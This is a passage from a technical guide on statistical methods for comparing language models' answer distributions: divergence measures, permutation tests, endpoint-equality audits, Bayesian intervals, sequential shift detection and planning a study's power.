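The correction is far less useful when there are few samples relative to the number of possible answers. A model that chooses evenly among 500 words has an entropy of 8.97 bits. A plug-in estimate from eight samples can't exceed 3 bits, even if every answer is different, and the correction adds at most 0.63 bits. Paninski uses 500 equally likely outcomes to show that such estimates can be far too low even when they vary little from one batch of samples to the next. For open-ended questions, comparing held-out scores with equal sample sizes is safer than estimating the entropy.

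### Two directions, and a symmetric alternative

Swapping the target and predictor usually changes the score. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite put tables in 0.7% of its replies, while a preview version did so in 13.9%. For this one behaviour, the divergence is 0.42 bits with the preview as target and the stable version as predictor, and 0.17 bits the other way round. The first figure is larger because the stable version's profile gives a very low probability to each table that appears in a preview reply. When the stable version is the target, almost none of the replies contain tables, which the preview's profile also makes likely.

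The purpose of the comparison should determine the direction. If a developer wants to know how much the new release will surprise people used to the old one, the new release is the target. Researchers who report both directions need a separate split-half baseline for each, because the baseline always comes from the target.

When neither model has a special role, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is a reasonable alternative. With M as the average of the two profiles P and Q, it equals

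½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

This is the same quantity as the entropy formula used for split halves. The average gives every answer at least half the probability that either model gives it, so the score is never infinite and needs no smoothing. The score also measures how much information one answer gives about which of two equally likely models produced it. For the two Gemini versions, knowing whether a reply contains a table gives 0.056 of the 1 bit needed to identify the version with certainty.

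For small differences, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about a quarter of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so values on the two scales aren't interchangeable. For example, the 70/30 and 50/50 profiles have a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.030 bits and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.119 bits. Unlike excess bits, the Jensen–Shannon divergence has no built-in baseline, so a comparison still needs a noise floor.

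### How the census score differs

The census uses the pooled answers of all other models as the predictor. For an answer a, Parikh's score is

−log₂ [(count of a in the pool + 1)/(N + V)]

where N is the number of answers in the pool and V is the number of distinct answers in the pool and the model's own samples together. For "Pick a word", the panel gave 816 answers with 122 distinct words, and 372 of the answers were *serendipity*. If one model says *serendipity* all eight times, the pool contains 808 other answers, 364 of them *serendipity*. The score is −log₂(365/930), or 1.35 bits. A word that no other model gave would score log₂ 930, or 9.86 bits.

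Unlike excess bits, this score has no self-baseline, so it combines the model's own entropy with its divergence from the pool. It validly measures how unusual the individual answers are, but it doesn't estimate the distance between two profiles.

One of Parikh's additional experiments shows how much the missing baseline can matter. He ran each prompt 20 times on open models saved at successive stages of training, and reported each version's own entropy as well as its surprisal. Before *supervised fine-tuning*, the stage in which a model learns from example replies, OLMo 3.1 32B had a surprisal of 5.88 bits and an entropy of 3.19 bits. Afterwards, its surprisal was 2.44 bits and its entropy was 1.35 bits. The fall in entropy accounts for 1.84 bits of the 3.44-bit fall in surprisal. The remaining 1.60 bits suggest that the model's profile also moved closer to the pool.

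These numbers are rough. An entropy estimated from the frequencies of twenty samples can't exceed 4.32 bits, so the first figure is probably too low, and some of the apparent divergence may be variation that the samples missed. Parikh also notes that the version without fine-tuning had to continue raw text, which inflates its surprisal.

Subtracting a split-half score from the published census scores would create a different problem, because the pool has hundreds of answers and the reference half has four. Suppose a model always answers *oak* and the answer list has five trees. Four samples give *oak* a probability of 5/9, so the split-half score is 0.85 bits. In the pool, *oak* makes up 95% of the answers and has a surprisal of 0.07 bits. The difference in sample size would therefore give the model an excess of about −0.77 bits. Repeatedly drawing four random answers from the pool would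 make the comparison fair.

### When token probabilities are available

With an open model, researchers can compute the probability of an answer instead of estimating it from counts. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. To estimate the divergence, researchers draw answers from the target and average log₂ p − log₂ q over them. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) calls this kind of difference "excess code length" and notes that it splits exactly into contributions from individual tokens if the two models tokenize the text compatibly.

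This estimate needs no split halves or smoothing, and on average it equals the true divergence, but it can be noisy. For the 70/30 target and the 50/50 predictor, each yes contributes 0.485 bits and each no contributes −0.737. The long-run average is 0.119 bits, but the average of five samples is negative 47% of the time. If an item has only a few possible answers, researchers can avoid this noise by summing p log₂(p/q) over all of them instead of sampling.

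Testers who have the target's full next-token distribution at each position in a text can compute its entropy, which measures the target's uncertainty, exactly. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) compares a model's entropy at each position with the surprisal of the actual token. The two should agree on average if the text follows the model's probabilities. When the text comes from the target itself, a persistent gap would suggest that the recorded probabilities don't match the settings that produced the samples, for example because the server used a different temperature.

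A model's probabilities can reveal preferences that are hard to see in its replies. Before fine-tuning, for example, a model may not give a usable one-word answer, so Parikh compared the probabilities that the open models gave to about six common candidate answers for each prompt. Even before fine-tuning, these models ranked the panel's most common answer first on 56–68% of prompts, against 17% by chance. Fine-tuning OLMo 3.1 32B left that figure at 68% but raised the most common answer's average share of the candidates' total probability from 0.44 to 0.58.

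Taylor and McCoy point out in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that differences between *tokenizers*, the programs that divide text into tokens, distort comparisons of average surprisal per token. The same total surprisal gives a lower average when a model divides an answer into four tokens instead of two, so it is better to compare totals for the whole answer. Reasoning models are also harder to compare, because the probability of their final answer depends on the reasoning they produced first, and researchers would have to average over many samples of that reasoning.

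Exact text probabilities also treat *Oak*, *oak* and "Oak." as different answers, though the census counts them as one. Two models can therefore differ substantially in their text while making the same choices. Kempf and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to find the tokens where models differed most, and the differences were mainly in low-level formatting. To compare choices, researchers should first add up the probabilities of all the texts that express the same choice.

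An average in bits can also hide a serious change in a rare behaviour. If a predictor gives a harmful reply once in 100,000 attempts and the target does so once in 1,000, the hundredfold increase adds only 0.005 bits to the divergence. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (Kulynych and Asoodeh, 2026) proposes a method for estimating an upper bound on such changes. Researchers sample replies from the first model and divide the second model's probability for each reply by the first model's. If the 10 highest ratios among 1,000 replies average 5, then any behaviour with a 1% rate in the first model should have a rate of at most about 5% in the second. The estimate requires access to both models' probabilities, and it needs more samples when some replies are far more likely under the second model than under the first.

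## Tests of whether two sets of answers come from one distribution

The *permutation test* can show whether an observed excess is larger than chance would produce. It works with almost any measure of difference and doesn't need a formula for how that measure behaves in small samples.

### The permutation test

If two models have the same profile, it makes no difference which model's name is attached to which answer. The test compares the real labels with many random ones:

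1. On each item, pool the two models' samples.
2. Shuffle the model labels within the item, so that each model keeps its original number of samples there.
3. Recompute the statistic over all items from the relabelled answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Count the relabellings that give a statistic at least as large as the real labels did. If there are b of these among B relabellings, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

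Suppose model A answers yes to an item five times out of five and model B once out of five. The ten answers can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. In 12 of these, the groups differ by at least as much as the real ones, so the p-value is 12/252, or 0.048. If A says yes four times and B once, 52 arrangements are at least as extreme and the p-value is 0.21. The smallest possible p-value with five answers from each model is 2/252, or 0.008, when one model always says yes and the other never does. It can't be lower because swapping the two groups produces the same gap. With three answers from each model there are only 20 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1 and a single item can't reach 0.05.

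Several items together can provide much stronger evidence than one. If the same model gives four yeses to the other's one on each of three items, the p-value for the difference in total yeses is 0.004. The number of relabellings also limits how small the p-value can be. With 10,000 relabellings, it can't be below 0.0001.

The test can use excess bits as its statistic if it repeats the whole procedure, including the split halves and the smoothing, for each relabelling. The relabelled answers then have the same small-sample bias as the real ones, so the bias can't create false positives, though it can still hide real differences. In the earlier example with five samples, a model that says yes 80% of the time had an expected excess of −0.018 bits as a predictor of a 70% target, and a test that looks for large values would rarely detect that difference. With the roles reversed, the expected excess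 is 0.069 bits. The two values sum to about 0.05 bits. With matched samples this sum is never negative on average, so it is the safer statistic when neither model has a special role.

A summed chi-square works directly on the counts. If A gave an answer a times and B gave it b times, out of the same number of samples, that answer contributes

(a − b)²/(a + b)

and the statistic adds these contributions over all answers and items. It ignores direction, so it can detect models that differ in opposite ways on different items. This costs some power when the direction is consistent. In the three-item example, the p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.03.

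A *kernel* distance suits long replies, which almost never repeat exactly. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two answers are. The statistic is the average similarity between two of A's answers, plus the average between two of B's, minus twice the average between one of A's and one of B's. Its expected value is zero if both models have the same profile, because answers from different models are then as similar, on average, as answers from the same model.

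The shuffle has to stay within items because answers to different questions aren't interchangeable. Suppose two models both say yes 95% of the time on ten items and 5% of the time on ten others, with eight samples per item. Shuffling within items produces chance gaps of about 2.4 percentage points in the overall share of yes answers. Shuffling all the answers together produces gaps of about 5.6 points, because one group often receives more answers to the items that usually get a yes. An observed gap of 8 points would be significant under the correct, within-item shuffle but not when all the answers are shuffled together.

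Shuffling answers across items can also produce false positives if failed requests leave the models with different numbers of answers per item. Suppose both models always answer yes to item 1 and no to item 2, but A has eight answers to item 1 and two to item 2, while B has two answers to item 1 and eight to item 2. A's overall share of yes is 80% and B's is 20%. Shuffling all 20 answers together gives a p-value of 0.02, even though the models behave identically. Shuffling within each item gives a p-value of 1, because all the answers to an item are the same.

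### These items or new ones

Shuffling the samples tests whether two models differ on the items in the study. Miller's warning against treating all the answers as independent applies to broader claims, such as that one model is generally more compliant than another.

Suppose two models answer ten items 50 times each, and both say yes about half the time overall. Their rates typically differ by 20 points on any one item, but in either direction, and the average difference across all items of this kind is zero. Researchers who treat each model's 500 answers as independent will calculate a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 3.2 points for the overall difference. The true standard error is about 7.1 points, because it includes the variation from choosing a different set of ten items. Testing at the 5% level, the researchers would wrongly find a difference across all items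 of this kind in about 38% of such studies. With 1,000 answers per item from each model, this would rise to 83%, because the calculated standard error shrinks but the variation from the choice of items does not.

A permutation test for the general claim picks items at random and swaps the two models' complete sets of answers to them. Because all the answers to an item move together, extra samples don't count as extra items. The null hypothesis is that the differences between the models are equally likely to favour either one. Five items allow only 32 patterns of swaps, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.06, however many samples each item has. With six items it is 0.03.

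This swap needs a statistic with a direction, such as a difference in compliance rates, because a symmetric distance stays the same when an item's labels are swapped. For excess bits, researchers can instead *bootstrap* the items by drawing the same number of items at random with replacement, averaging their excess, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages gives an interval for the average excess on similar items. A group of items that are rewordings of each other, like "gemstone" and "precious stone", should count as one unit.

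In the One-Word Census, eight samples per prompt were enough to separate two models. Claude Fable 5 scored 1.76 bits against the rest of the panel and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.19, a difference of 0.57 bits. Parikh shuffled the labels within each category 10,000 times and reports a p-value below 0.001. Fable 5 gave only about 1.6 different answers per prompt in eight samples, and some of its unusual answers never varied. For example, it named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit all eight times. When Parikh scored only each model's most common answer, the gap was 0.73 bits. He also repeated the prompts with a requested temperature of 0, but the Claude endpoints ignored the setting, so the run was effectively a replication. It gave a gap of 0.47 bits.

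It isn't clear whether the p-value applies only to these 96 prompts. Parikh calls the test a "paired permutation over categories", which suggests he swapped complete sets of answers. But his note on the method describes shuffling labels within each category, which could mean shuffling individual answers. The p-value also doesn't account for the thousands of other pairs he could have chosen. And because the census score isn't a distance between two profiles, the test doesn't show how far apart the two models are.

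### Model Equality Testing

The best-known application of these ideas to language models is an audit of companies that host open models. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) asked whether an endpoint (a model as one company serves it) gives the same distribution of answers as the published weights. The distributions could differ if the company *quantized* the model (stored its weights with fewer bits) to reduce costs, fine-tuned it, or added a watermark to its text.

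An auditor chooses a set of prompts and collects N prompt–answer pairs from the reference model and N from the endpoint. The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt, the two have the same distribution of answers. Gao and colleagues used the kernel distance described above, the *maximum mean discrepancy*, and compared only answers to the same prompt.

Their most successful kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If two reference answers match in 20 of 50 positions on average, two endpoint answers in 24, and one of each in 19, the distance is 20 + 24 − 2 × 19, or 6. Because this kernel compares each position separately, it can't distinguish a model that writes "red cat" half the time and "blue dog" half the time from one that writes "red dog" and "blue cat" equally often. A kernel that counts only exact matches can distinguish them and works well for one-word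 answers, but long answers rarely match exactly. In one simulation with ten samples per prompt, the position kernel detected a 4-bit version of a model in 93% of trials, compared with 5% for exact matching.

In the main simulations, five models continued 25 Wikipedia passages in five languages for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test's median power was 77.4% across quantized and watermarked versions. Comparing the reference model with itself gave a false-positive rate close to the intended 5%.

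The test's power varied greatly between models. It detected 8-bit versions in 79% of trials for Llama-3 8B but only 8% for Llama-3.1 8B. It also had little power to distinguish 16-bit weights from 32-bit weights. Because commercial endpoints return text rather than tokens, Gao and colleagues repeated the simulations using characters, which lowered the power. Detection of the 8-bit version of Llama-3 8B fell to 30%, but taking fifty samples per prompt raised it to 96%. The test detected complete replacements more easily, catching every swap between different model families and most swaps within the Llama family.

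Because the auditors could sample the reference model without limit, they usually obtained p-values by comparing fresh batches of its answers with each other. Their permutation test gave similar power. As written, it shuffles all the prompt–answer pairs together, which is valid in their formulation because each pair has its own randomly drawn prompt. The same shuffling would reduce power in a study with a fixed number of samples per prompt.

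The audit covered 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies in the summer of 2024, and each test cost less than a dollar. Since 16-bit serving is common, an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from both the 16-bit and the 32-bit reference at the 1% level. Gao and colleagues repeated each test on ten sets of samples and required at least half of the repeats to fail, with a stricter threshold for models tested on several tasks. Eleven endpoints failed: all four from Amazon, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks.

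One of Amazon's endpoints failed narrowly, with 58% of tests rejecting, and one of Replicate's passed narrowly, with 48%. Some of the endpoints that passed may not have been faithful, because the procedure never flagged an 8-bit version of Llama-3 8B, although it always flagged the 4-bit versions. All the endpoints from Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed. The paper states that no provider learned of the research before publication.

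A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not whether they are worse. The full-precision Llama-3.1 8B solved 67% of a set of coding problems. Perplexity's version solved 6%, but the Fireworks version solved 68% and still failed the audit. The test also can't identify the cause of a difference, since it detects a wrong temperature setting as readily as a change in the weights.

A dishonest provider could make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If that model supplies 10% of the answers, the endpoint's distribution of answers moves only a tenth of the way towards that model's. The kernel distance is squared, so it is only 1% of what it would be if the cheaper model supplied every answer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test designed for this situation. The auditor can run the reference model without limit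 but gets one completion per paid request, and the prompts must look like ordinary traffic so that the provider can't treat them differently.

### When exact equality is too strict

With enough samples, a test will detect differences that nobody cares about. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) gives the example of writing a name with or without dots, which changes the distribution of answers but not the meaning of the question. A user who considers the two questions equivalent will regard such detections as false positives, which become more frequent as the number of samples grows.

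The remedy is a *composite null hypothesis*, which includes several distributions that count as "no difference". The paper's test lets the user specify a set of acceptable rewordings. Gao and colleagues similarly accepted two levels of precision, although this reduced the power of their test. *API-TAIL* (2026) applies the idea to the many legitimate ways of serving one model. On real providers of two model families, its test met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest endpoints and detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests. A composite null is useful only if the list of acceptable differences is right. If the list includes 8-bit quantization, for example, the test will not catch a provider that quantizes to 8 bits without telling its customers.

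### Intervals from few items

A p-value doesn't show how large a difference is, so researchers usually report an interval as well. The standard 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the average of many independent observations having a nearly normal distribution (the central limit theorem).

With few items, this interval is often too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests with between 3 and 100 right-or-wrong questions. Even with 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time, so bootstrapping a few items will make the estimate of excess bits look more precise than it is.

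The standard formula fails most obviously when every answer is the same. If a model answers yes eight times out of eight, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which shows no uncertainty despite the small sample. The *Wilson interval*, which is designed for proportions, runs from 68% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate as equally plausible runs from 66% to 99.7%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either interval for a single model.

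For comparisons between models, they recommend Bayesian methods, in which researchers draw many plausible rates for each model, given its answers, and look at the differences between them. If A says yes seven times out of eight and B four times, A's rate is higher in 93% of the draws. This is the probability that A's rate is higher rather than lower, and the calculation assumes that the rates aren't exactly equal, so it can't serve as evidence that the models differ. A permutation test, which tests whether both sets of answers come from one distribution, gives a p-value of 0.28 on the same data.

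Bowyer and colleagues also simulated studies in which both models answer the same questions, or in which the questions come in groups, such as several about one text. In both cases, the non-Bayesian methods they tried gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. But these simulations favour the Bayesian methods, because the true rates came from the same distributions that the Bayesian analysis assumed. When the researchers changed the distributions, the Bayesian intervals did less well, though generally still no worse than the standard ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software package for small evaluations, uses a non-Bayesian framework overall, but one of the intervals it recommends is Bayesian.

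*Don't Pass@k* (2025) extends the Bayesian approach to items with more than two possible outcomes. It uses a *Dirichlet prior*, an initial assumption about the probabilities of all the answers. If this prior treats every profile as equally plausible, the average estimate for an answer is (c + 1)/(n + k), the same add-one smoothing used in excess bits. The paper recommends declaring a difference only when two models' intervals don't overlap. For two equally precise estimates with 95% intervals, this rule corresponds to a p-value threshold of about 0.006, which is stricter than the 0.05 it appears to use. The rule also loses the advantage of giving both models the same items. If an item is hard for both, its difficulty cancels out in the difference between them, so a paired comparison can show a clear difference even when the intervals overlap.

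### Hierarchical models

A *hierarchical model* assumes that the differences on individual items vary around a common average. It estimates the average, the amount of variation and each item's difference together from the data. This moves each item's estimate towards the average, and noisier estimates move further.

If two models both say yes about half the time, the gap between them on one item, measured with eight samples from each, has a standard error of 25 points. Suppose the true gaps average 5 points across items, with a standard deviation of about 20. The weight on an item's own data is then 20²/(20² + 25²), or 0.39, so an observed gap of 50 points shrinks to 5 + 0.39 × 45, or about 23 points. This adjustment matters most when a report singles out the item with the largest gap in a study, because chance has probably exaggerated that gap.

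*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) used this approach to compare two classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) on many datasets. Analysing the datasets together gave smaller estimation errors than taking the average result on each one separately. The model also gives the probability that two classifiers are practically equivalent, which an ordinary significance test can't do.

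Hierarchical models also handle repeated measurements. In the evaluation of Google's educational model *LearnLM* (2024), each participant tried every system several times and each expert rated every system several times. The researchers used hierarchical regressions so that ten ratings from one expert wouldn't count as much as ratings from ten experts. Repeated samples on one item should be treated the same way. But with only four or five items, even a hierarchical model can't reliably estimate how much the differences vary, and the result depends heavily on the initial assumptions.

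### Testing repeatedly

Developers and auditors often want to monitor a model continuously instead of testing it once. An ordinary test is valid only if they fix the number of samples in advance. If they check after every batch and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, each check adds another chance of a false positive. With five equally spaced checks, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 14%, and with ten it is about 19%. If they keep checking indefinitely, they will eventually report a difference between any two identical models. Adding samples until an interval is narrow enough, as *Don't Pass@k* recommends, is much less risky, because the width depends mainly on the number of samples and not on which model is ahead.

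*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that allows unlimited checks. It measures the evidence by the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the model has changed. Both versions of the model answer each new prompt, and an automatic scorer rates the answers, for example for toxicity. In a simple version of the bet, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1.4 if only the new version's answer is toxic, multiplied by 0.6 if only the old version's is, and otherwise unchanged. If the model hasn't changed, gains and losses are equally likely, so the gambler can't expect to make money.

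According to *Ville's inequality*, the probability that a gambler in a fair game ever multiplies the starting money by 20 is at most 1/20. The auditor can therefore check after every prompt and report a change when the total reaches 20, with a false-positive rate of at most 5% over the whole period. In the simple version of the test, nine toxic answers from the new version of the model alone would be enough, since 1.4⁹ is 20.7. The actual test uses a small neural network to choose the bets. It learns only from earlier answers, because a gambler who could see the next result before betting could make money even in a fair game.

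Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of the changes even for the versions closest to the original Llama 3 model, and it needed fewer prompts for versions further away. When they compared each original model with itself, false positives stayed below 5%. Their 24 repetitions of that comparison are too few to confirm the rate precisely, but the mathematical guarantee on false positives doesn't depend on the experiment.

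The test can also ignore small changes. The auditor sets a tolerance, and the gambler pays a small matching fee on every bet, so the gambler profits only if the change is larger than the tolerance. In one experiment, the tolerance was the distance between Llama 3 with its normal sampling settings and with different ones. The test still detected all five versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. When the researchers raised the tolerance above a version's distance from the original, the detections largely disappeared. In two cases the test still reported a change in 3 of 24 runs, which could be chance or an error in estimating the distance.

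Each prompt in this test is new and receives one answer from each version, so the prompt is the unit of analysis and the result applies to other prompts from the same source. But the test detects only changes that affect the scores. If a new version is equally toxic but expresses different opinions, a toxicity scorer will miss the change. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test isn't designed to find backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. Ordinary prompts would almost never contain the trigger, so the backdoor would almost never affect the scores.

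## Working out power and false positives before the study

Before collecting answers, researchers can estimate how often a planned test will detect a difference of a given size and how often it will show one that doesn't exist. A formula is enough for simple designs, and for more complicated ones they can simulate the study.

### A formula for the number of items

Miller gives a formula for the number of items needed to compare two models' average scores:

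n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

δ is the true difference the study should be able to detect. The first factor depends on the chosen error rates. For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. σ_A² is model A's run-to-run variance on an average item, and K_A is the number of samples it gives per item. ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies from item to item.

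The formula assumes that both models answer the same items. In that case

ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)

where x_A and x_B are the models' mean scores on an item. If the same items are hard for both models, the covariance is positive and pairing the scores by item reduces the noise at no cost.

In Miller's example, each model's mean scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Without pairing, the item variance of the difference is 1/12 + 1/12, or 1/6. Miller writes that pairing cuts this by a third, to 1/9, and that a study then needs about 969 items to detect a 3-point difference, assuming no run-to-run noise. This seems to be a slip, because the covariance is 1/24 and subtracting it twice leaves 1/12. Pairing therefore halves the variance, and the study needs only 727 items. The figure of 969 would be correct if the correlation were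 1/3. His advice that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions is still reasonable, because most real answers vary between runs.

Solving the formula for δ gives the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true difference that a design detects with the chosen power. Suppose a test has 198 items and each model's run-to-run variance is 1/6, as in another of Miller's examples. With the corrected ω², the minimum detectable effect is 12.9 percentage points with one sample per item and 6.8 with ten, whereas Miller reports 13.2 and 7.5. Even unlimited samples per item would still leave it at 5.7 points, because the choice of items adds noise too.

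Miller assumed these variances for illustration. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured them on many tests, comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, random variation in the answers usually added more noise than the choice of items. In one comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the standard error from random variation in the answers was about six times the standard error from the choice of tasks. Averaging 36 answers per task would make the two equal and cut the total standard error by about three quarters.

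Wang also works through HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models that each solve about half of the problems must differ by 11 points to reach p < 0.05 if the analyst ignores the pairing. The threshold falls to 8 points with pairing, and to 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging over many answers. These thresholds are too low for planning a study, because a true difference of exactly that size would miss significance half the time. For 80% power, the true difference has to be 2.80/1.96 times as large, or about 16, 11 and 3 to 6 points.

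On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the choice of items contributed more noise than randomness in the model's answers at a temperature of 0.2, but less at 0.8. The balance could also be different for word choices or compliance with harmful requests, because all of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers.

### One item or forty

For a single yes/no item there is no item variance, so the formula gives the number of samples per model directly. If one model says yes 70% of the time and the other 50%, the study needs

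7.85 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.2²

or about 90 samples from each. This is an analytic approximation that treats the counts as normally distributed, as are the other power figures here and in the next subsection. In the earlier example with 100 samples from the new release, the power was 98% because the old release's probability was already known. When both models have to be sampled 100 times, it is about 84%. The required number also grows quickly as the difference shrinks. For 60% against 50%, it is about 385 samples per model.

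Taking 90 samples on every item is rarely practical, but a study can combine weak evidence from many items. Suppose a study takes ten samples from each model on each of forty yes/no items and adds up the items' chi-square statistics. If the models are identical, each item adds about 1 on average, so the total is around 40, and it exceeds 55.8 in 5% of studies. If one model answers yes 70% of the time on an item and the other 50%, that item adds about another 0.83 on average. If all forty items have this gap, the average total is about 73 and the power is 89%. If only ten of them do, the average total is about 48 and the power is 23%.

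The same study could instead test the *signed average*, the mean difference in the share of yes answers. If all forty gaps are in the same direction, this test is almost certain to detect a difference. If only ten items differ, all in the same direction, its power is about 30%, slightly higher than the chi-square's. But if model A says yes more often on twenty items and less often on the other twenty, the gaps cancel. The signed average is then significant in only about 5% of studies, the same as for identical models, whereas the chi-square still has 89% power.

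Researchers should therefore choose a test based on what they expect. A safety team that wants to know whether a new release complies more often should test for a change in that direction. If a team is looking for any change in behaviour, a signed average could miss a large one because increases and decreases can cancel out.

### More items or more samples

If a new item costs no more than another sample and the claim is about items in general, it is better to add items, according to Miller's formula. Suppose a team can collect 1,000 answers from each model. Under the same assumptions as before, the minimum detectable effect is 5.7 points with 1,000 items sampled once each, and 9.6 points with 100 items sampled ten times each. The run-to-run noise in the overall average is the same in both designs because it depends only on the total number of answers, but the noise from the choice of items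 is smaller with 1,000 items.

Writing and checking a good item often costs far more than collecting an answer. For a fixed budget, the best number of samples per item is then

K = √[(σ_A² + σ_B²)/ω² × (cost of an item)/(cost of one answer from each model)]

In Miller's example the ratio of variances is 4, so if an item costs 25 times as much as a pair of answers, the best K is 10. This also explains why Wang can recommend averaging many answers. An existing benchmark has a fixed number of questions, and once a study has used them all, it can reduce the noise only by collecting more answers to each.

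For a claim about only the items in the study, more samples per item can be better than more items. The table uses the summed chi-square to compare two designs with 400 answers per model, one with forty items and the other with ten chosen at random from those forty.

| True difference among the forty items | Power with 40 items, 10 samples each | Power with 10 items, 40 samples each |
|---|---|---|
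| All differ, 70% against 50% | 89% | 99% |
| Ten differ, 70% against 50% | 23% | 44% |
| Two differ, 100% against 0% | Over 99% | 47% |

In the top two rows, fewer items do better because every item adds chance variation to the statistic, whether or not the models differ on it. In the bottom row, the models differ sharply on only two items. Ten samples are enough to detect the difference, but a random selection of ten items misses both of those items 56% of the time. More items therefore help most when the models behave alike almost everywhere and differ sharply in a few places. Results from ten items also give no information about the thirty left out.

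Several recent papers have studied the trade-off on real models. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) used language models as simulated survey respondents and tested whether their answers differed between a question about sneakers and one about boots. For nearly every model, twenty wordings with five answers each gave substantially more power than five wordings with twenty answers each. Wordings act as items here because the claim is about the product, not one exact sentence. Some models almost always or almost never said yes. The test had little power for those models however the researchers divided the answers, because their answers to the two questions hardly differed.

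Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used a pilot of 30 questions from a multiple-choice test to decide how to spend the rest of a budget. Differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance, so the plan added the 170 remaining questions before any new prompt wordings. Adding only questions could not reduce the error further once all of them were in use. The planned allocation roughly halved the error.

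The trade-off between more items and more repeats per item changes for measures built from squared differences, such as the summed chi-square. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the best allocation for an estimate that contains squared noise, which shrinks faster with repeated samples than ordinary noise does. The formula implies that the best number of repeats per item depends on the size of the squared noise relative to the differences between items, but not on the budget, so a larger budget should go entirely into more items.

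Researchers don't have to give every item the same number of samples either. The method in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) stops sampling an item once its estimate is precise enough. In a planned evaluation of 200 items with ten runs each, it removed 57% to 97% of the runs across nine settings, and the overall conclusions were equivalent. The method in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs. With 1,100 outputs per model on a set of programming problems, the median width of its confidence intervals was 30.6% smaller than with random sampling. Random sampling would need about twice as many outputs to match that width.

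### Simulating the study

Formulas don't exist for most of the procedures in a behavioural comparison. For example, no simple formula gives the power of a permutation test on excess bits with split halves and smoothing. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend simulation for such cases: generate many artificial datasets with a known difference, analyse each one as planned, and count the significant results. For two language models, the procedure is:

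1. Collect a pilot from one model and turn it into a profile, with a probability for every answer to every item.
2. Choose the number of items and samples for the planned study.
3. Draw both models' answers from this one profile, run the complete analysis and record whether it reports a difference. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The share of reported differences is the false-positive rate.
4. Make a second profile at a stated distance from the first. Draw one model's answers from each profile, and repeat the analysis as before. The share of reported differences is the power. If the test has a direction, count only results with the correct one.
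5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with other numbers of items and samples and with other distances, then choose the cheapest design with acceptable rates.

Researchers can make the second profile by mixing the first with the profile of a clearly different model. Giving the other model a weight of 0.1 changes each answer's probability by a tenth of the gap between the two models. The distance in bits shrinks faster than this gap. A 70/30 target differs from a 50/50 predictor by 0.119 bits, but moving the target halfway to the predictor, to 60/40, leaves only 0.029 bits, about a quarter as much. A researcher who plans in bits should therefore also state the gap in percentage points, which is easier to judge.

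Simulating both models from the same profile gives the right null hypothesis for a claim about only the items in the study. For a claim about items in general, that null is too easy, because the simulation would not reveal the false positives that come from treating all the answers as independent. Each simulated study for the general claim needs a new random draw of items, and under the null the two models must differ on individual items by amounts that average zero across the whole population of items.

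The simulated analysis should include every choice made in the real one. It should merge spelling variants and handle missing answers in the same way, and use the same smoothing constant, number of splits, exclusions and stopping rule. If the researchers would try a second statistic whenever the first finds nothing, the simulation should too, because extra tests create more chances for a false positive. For example, four independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, will produce at least one false positive in 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, of studies.

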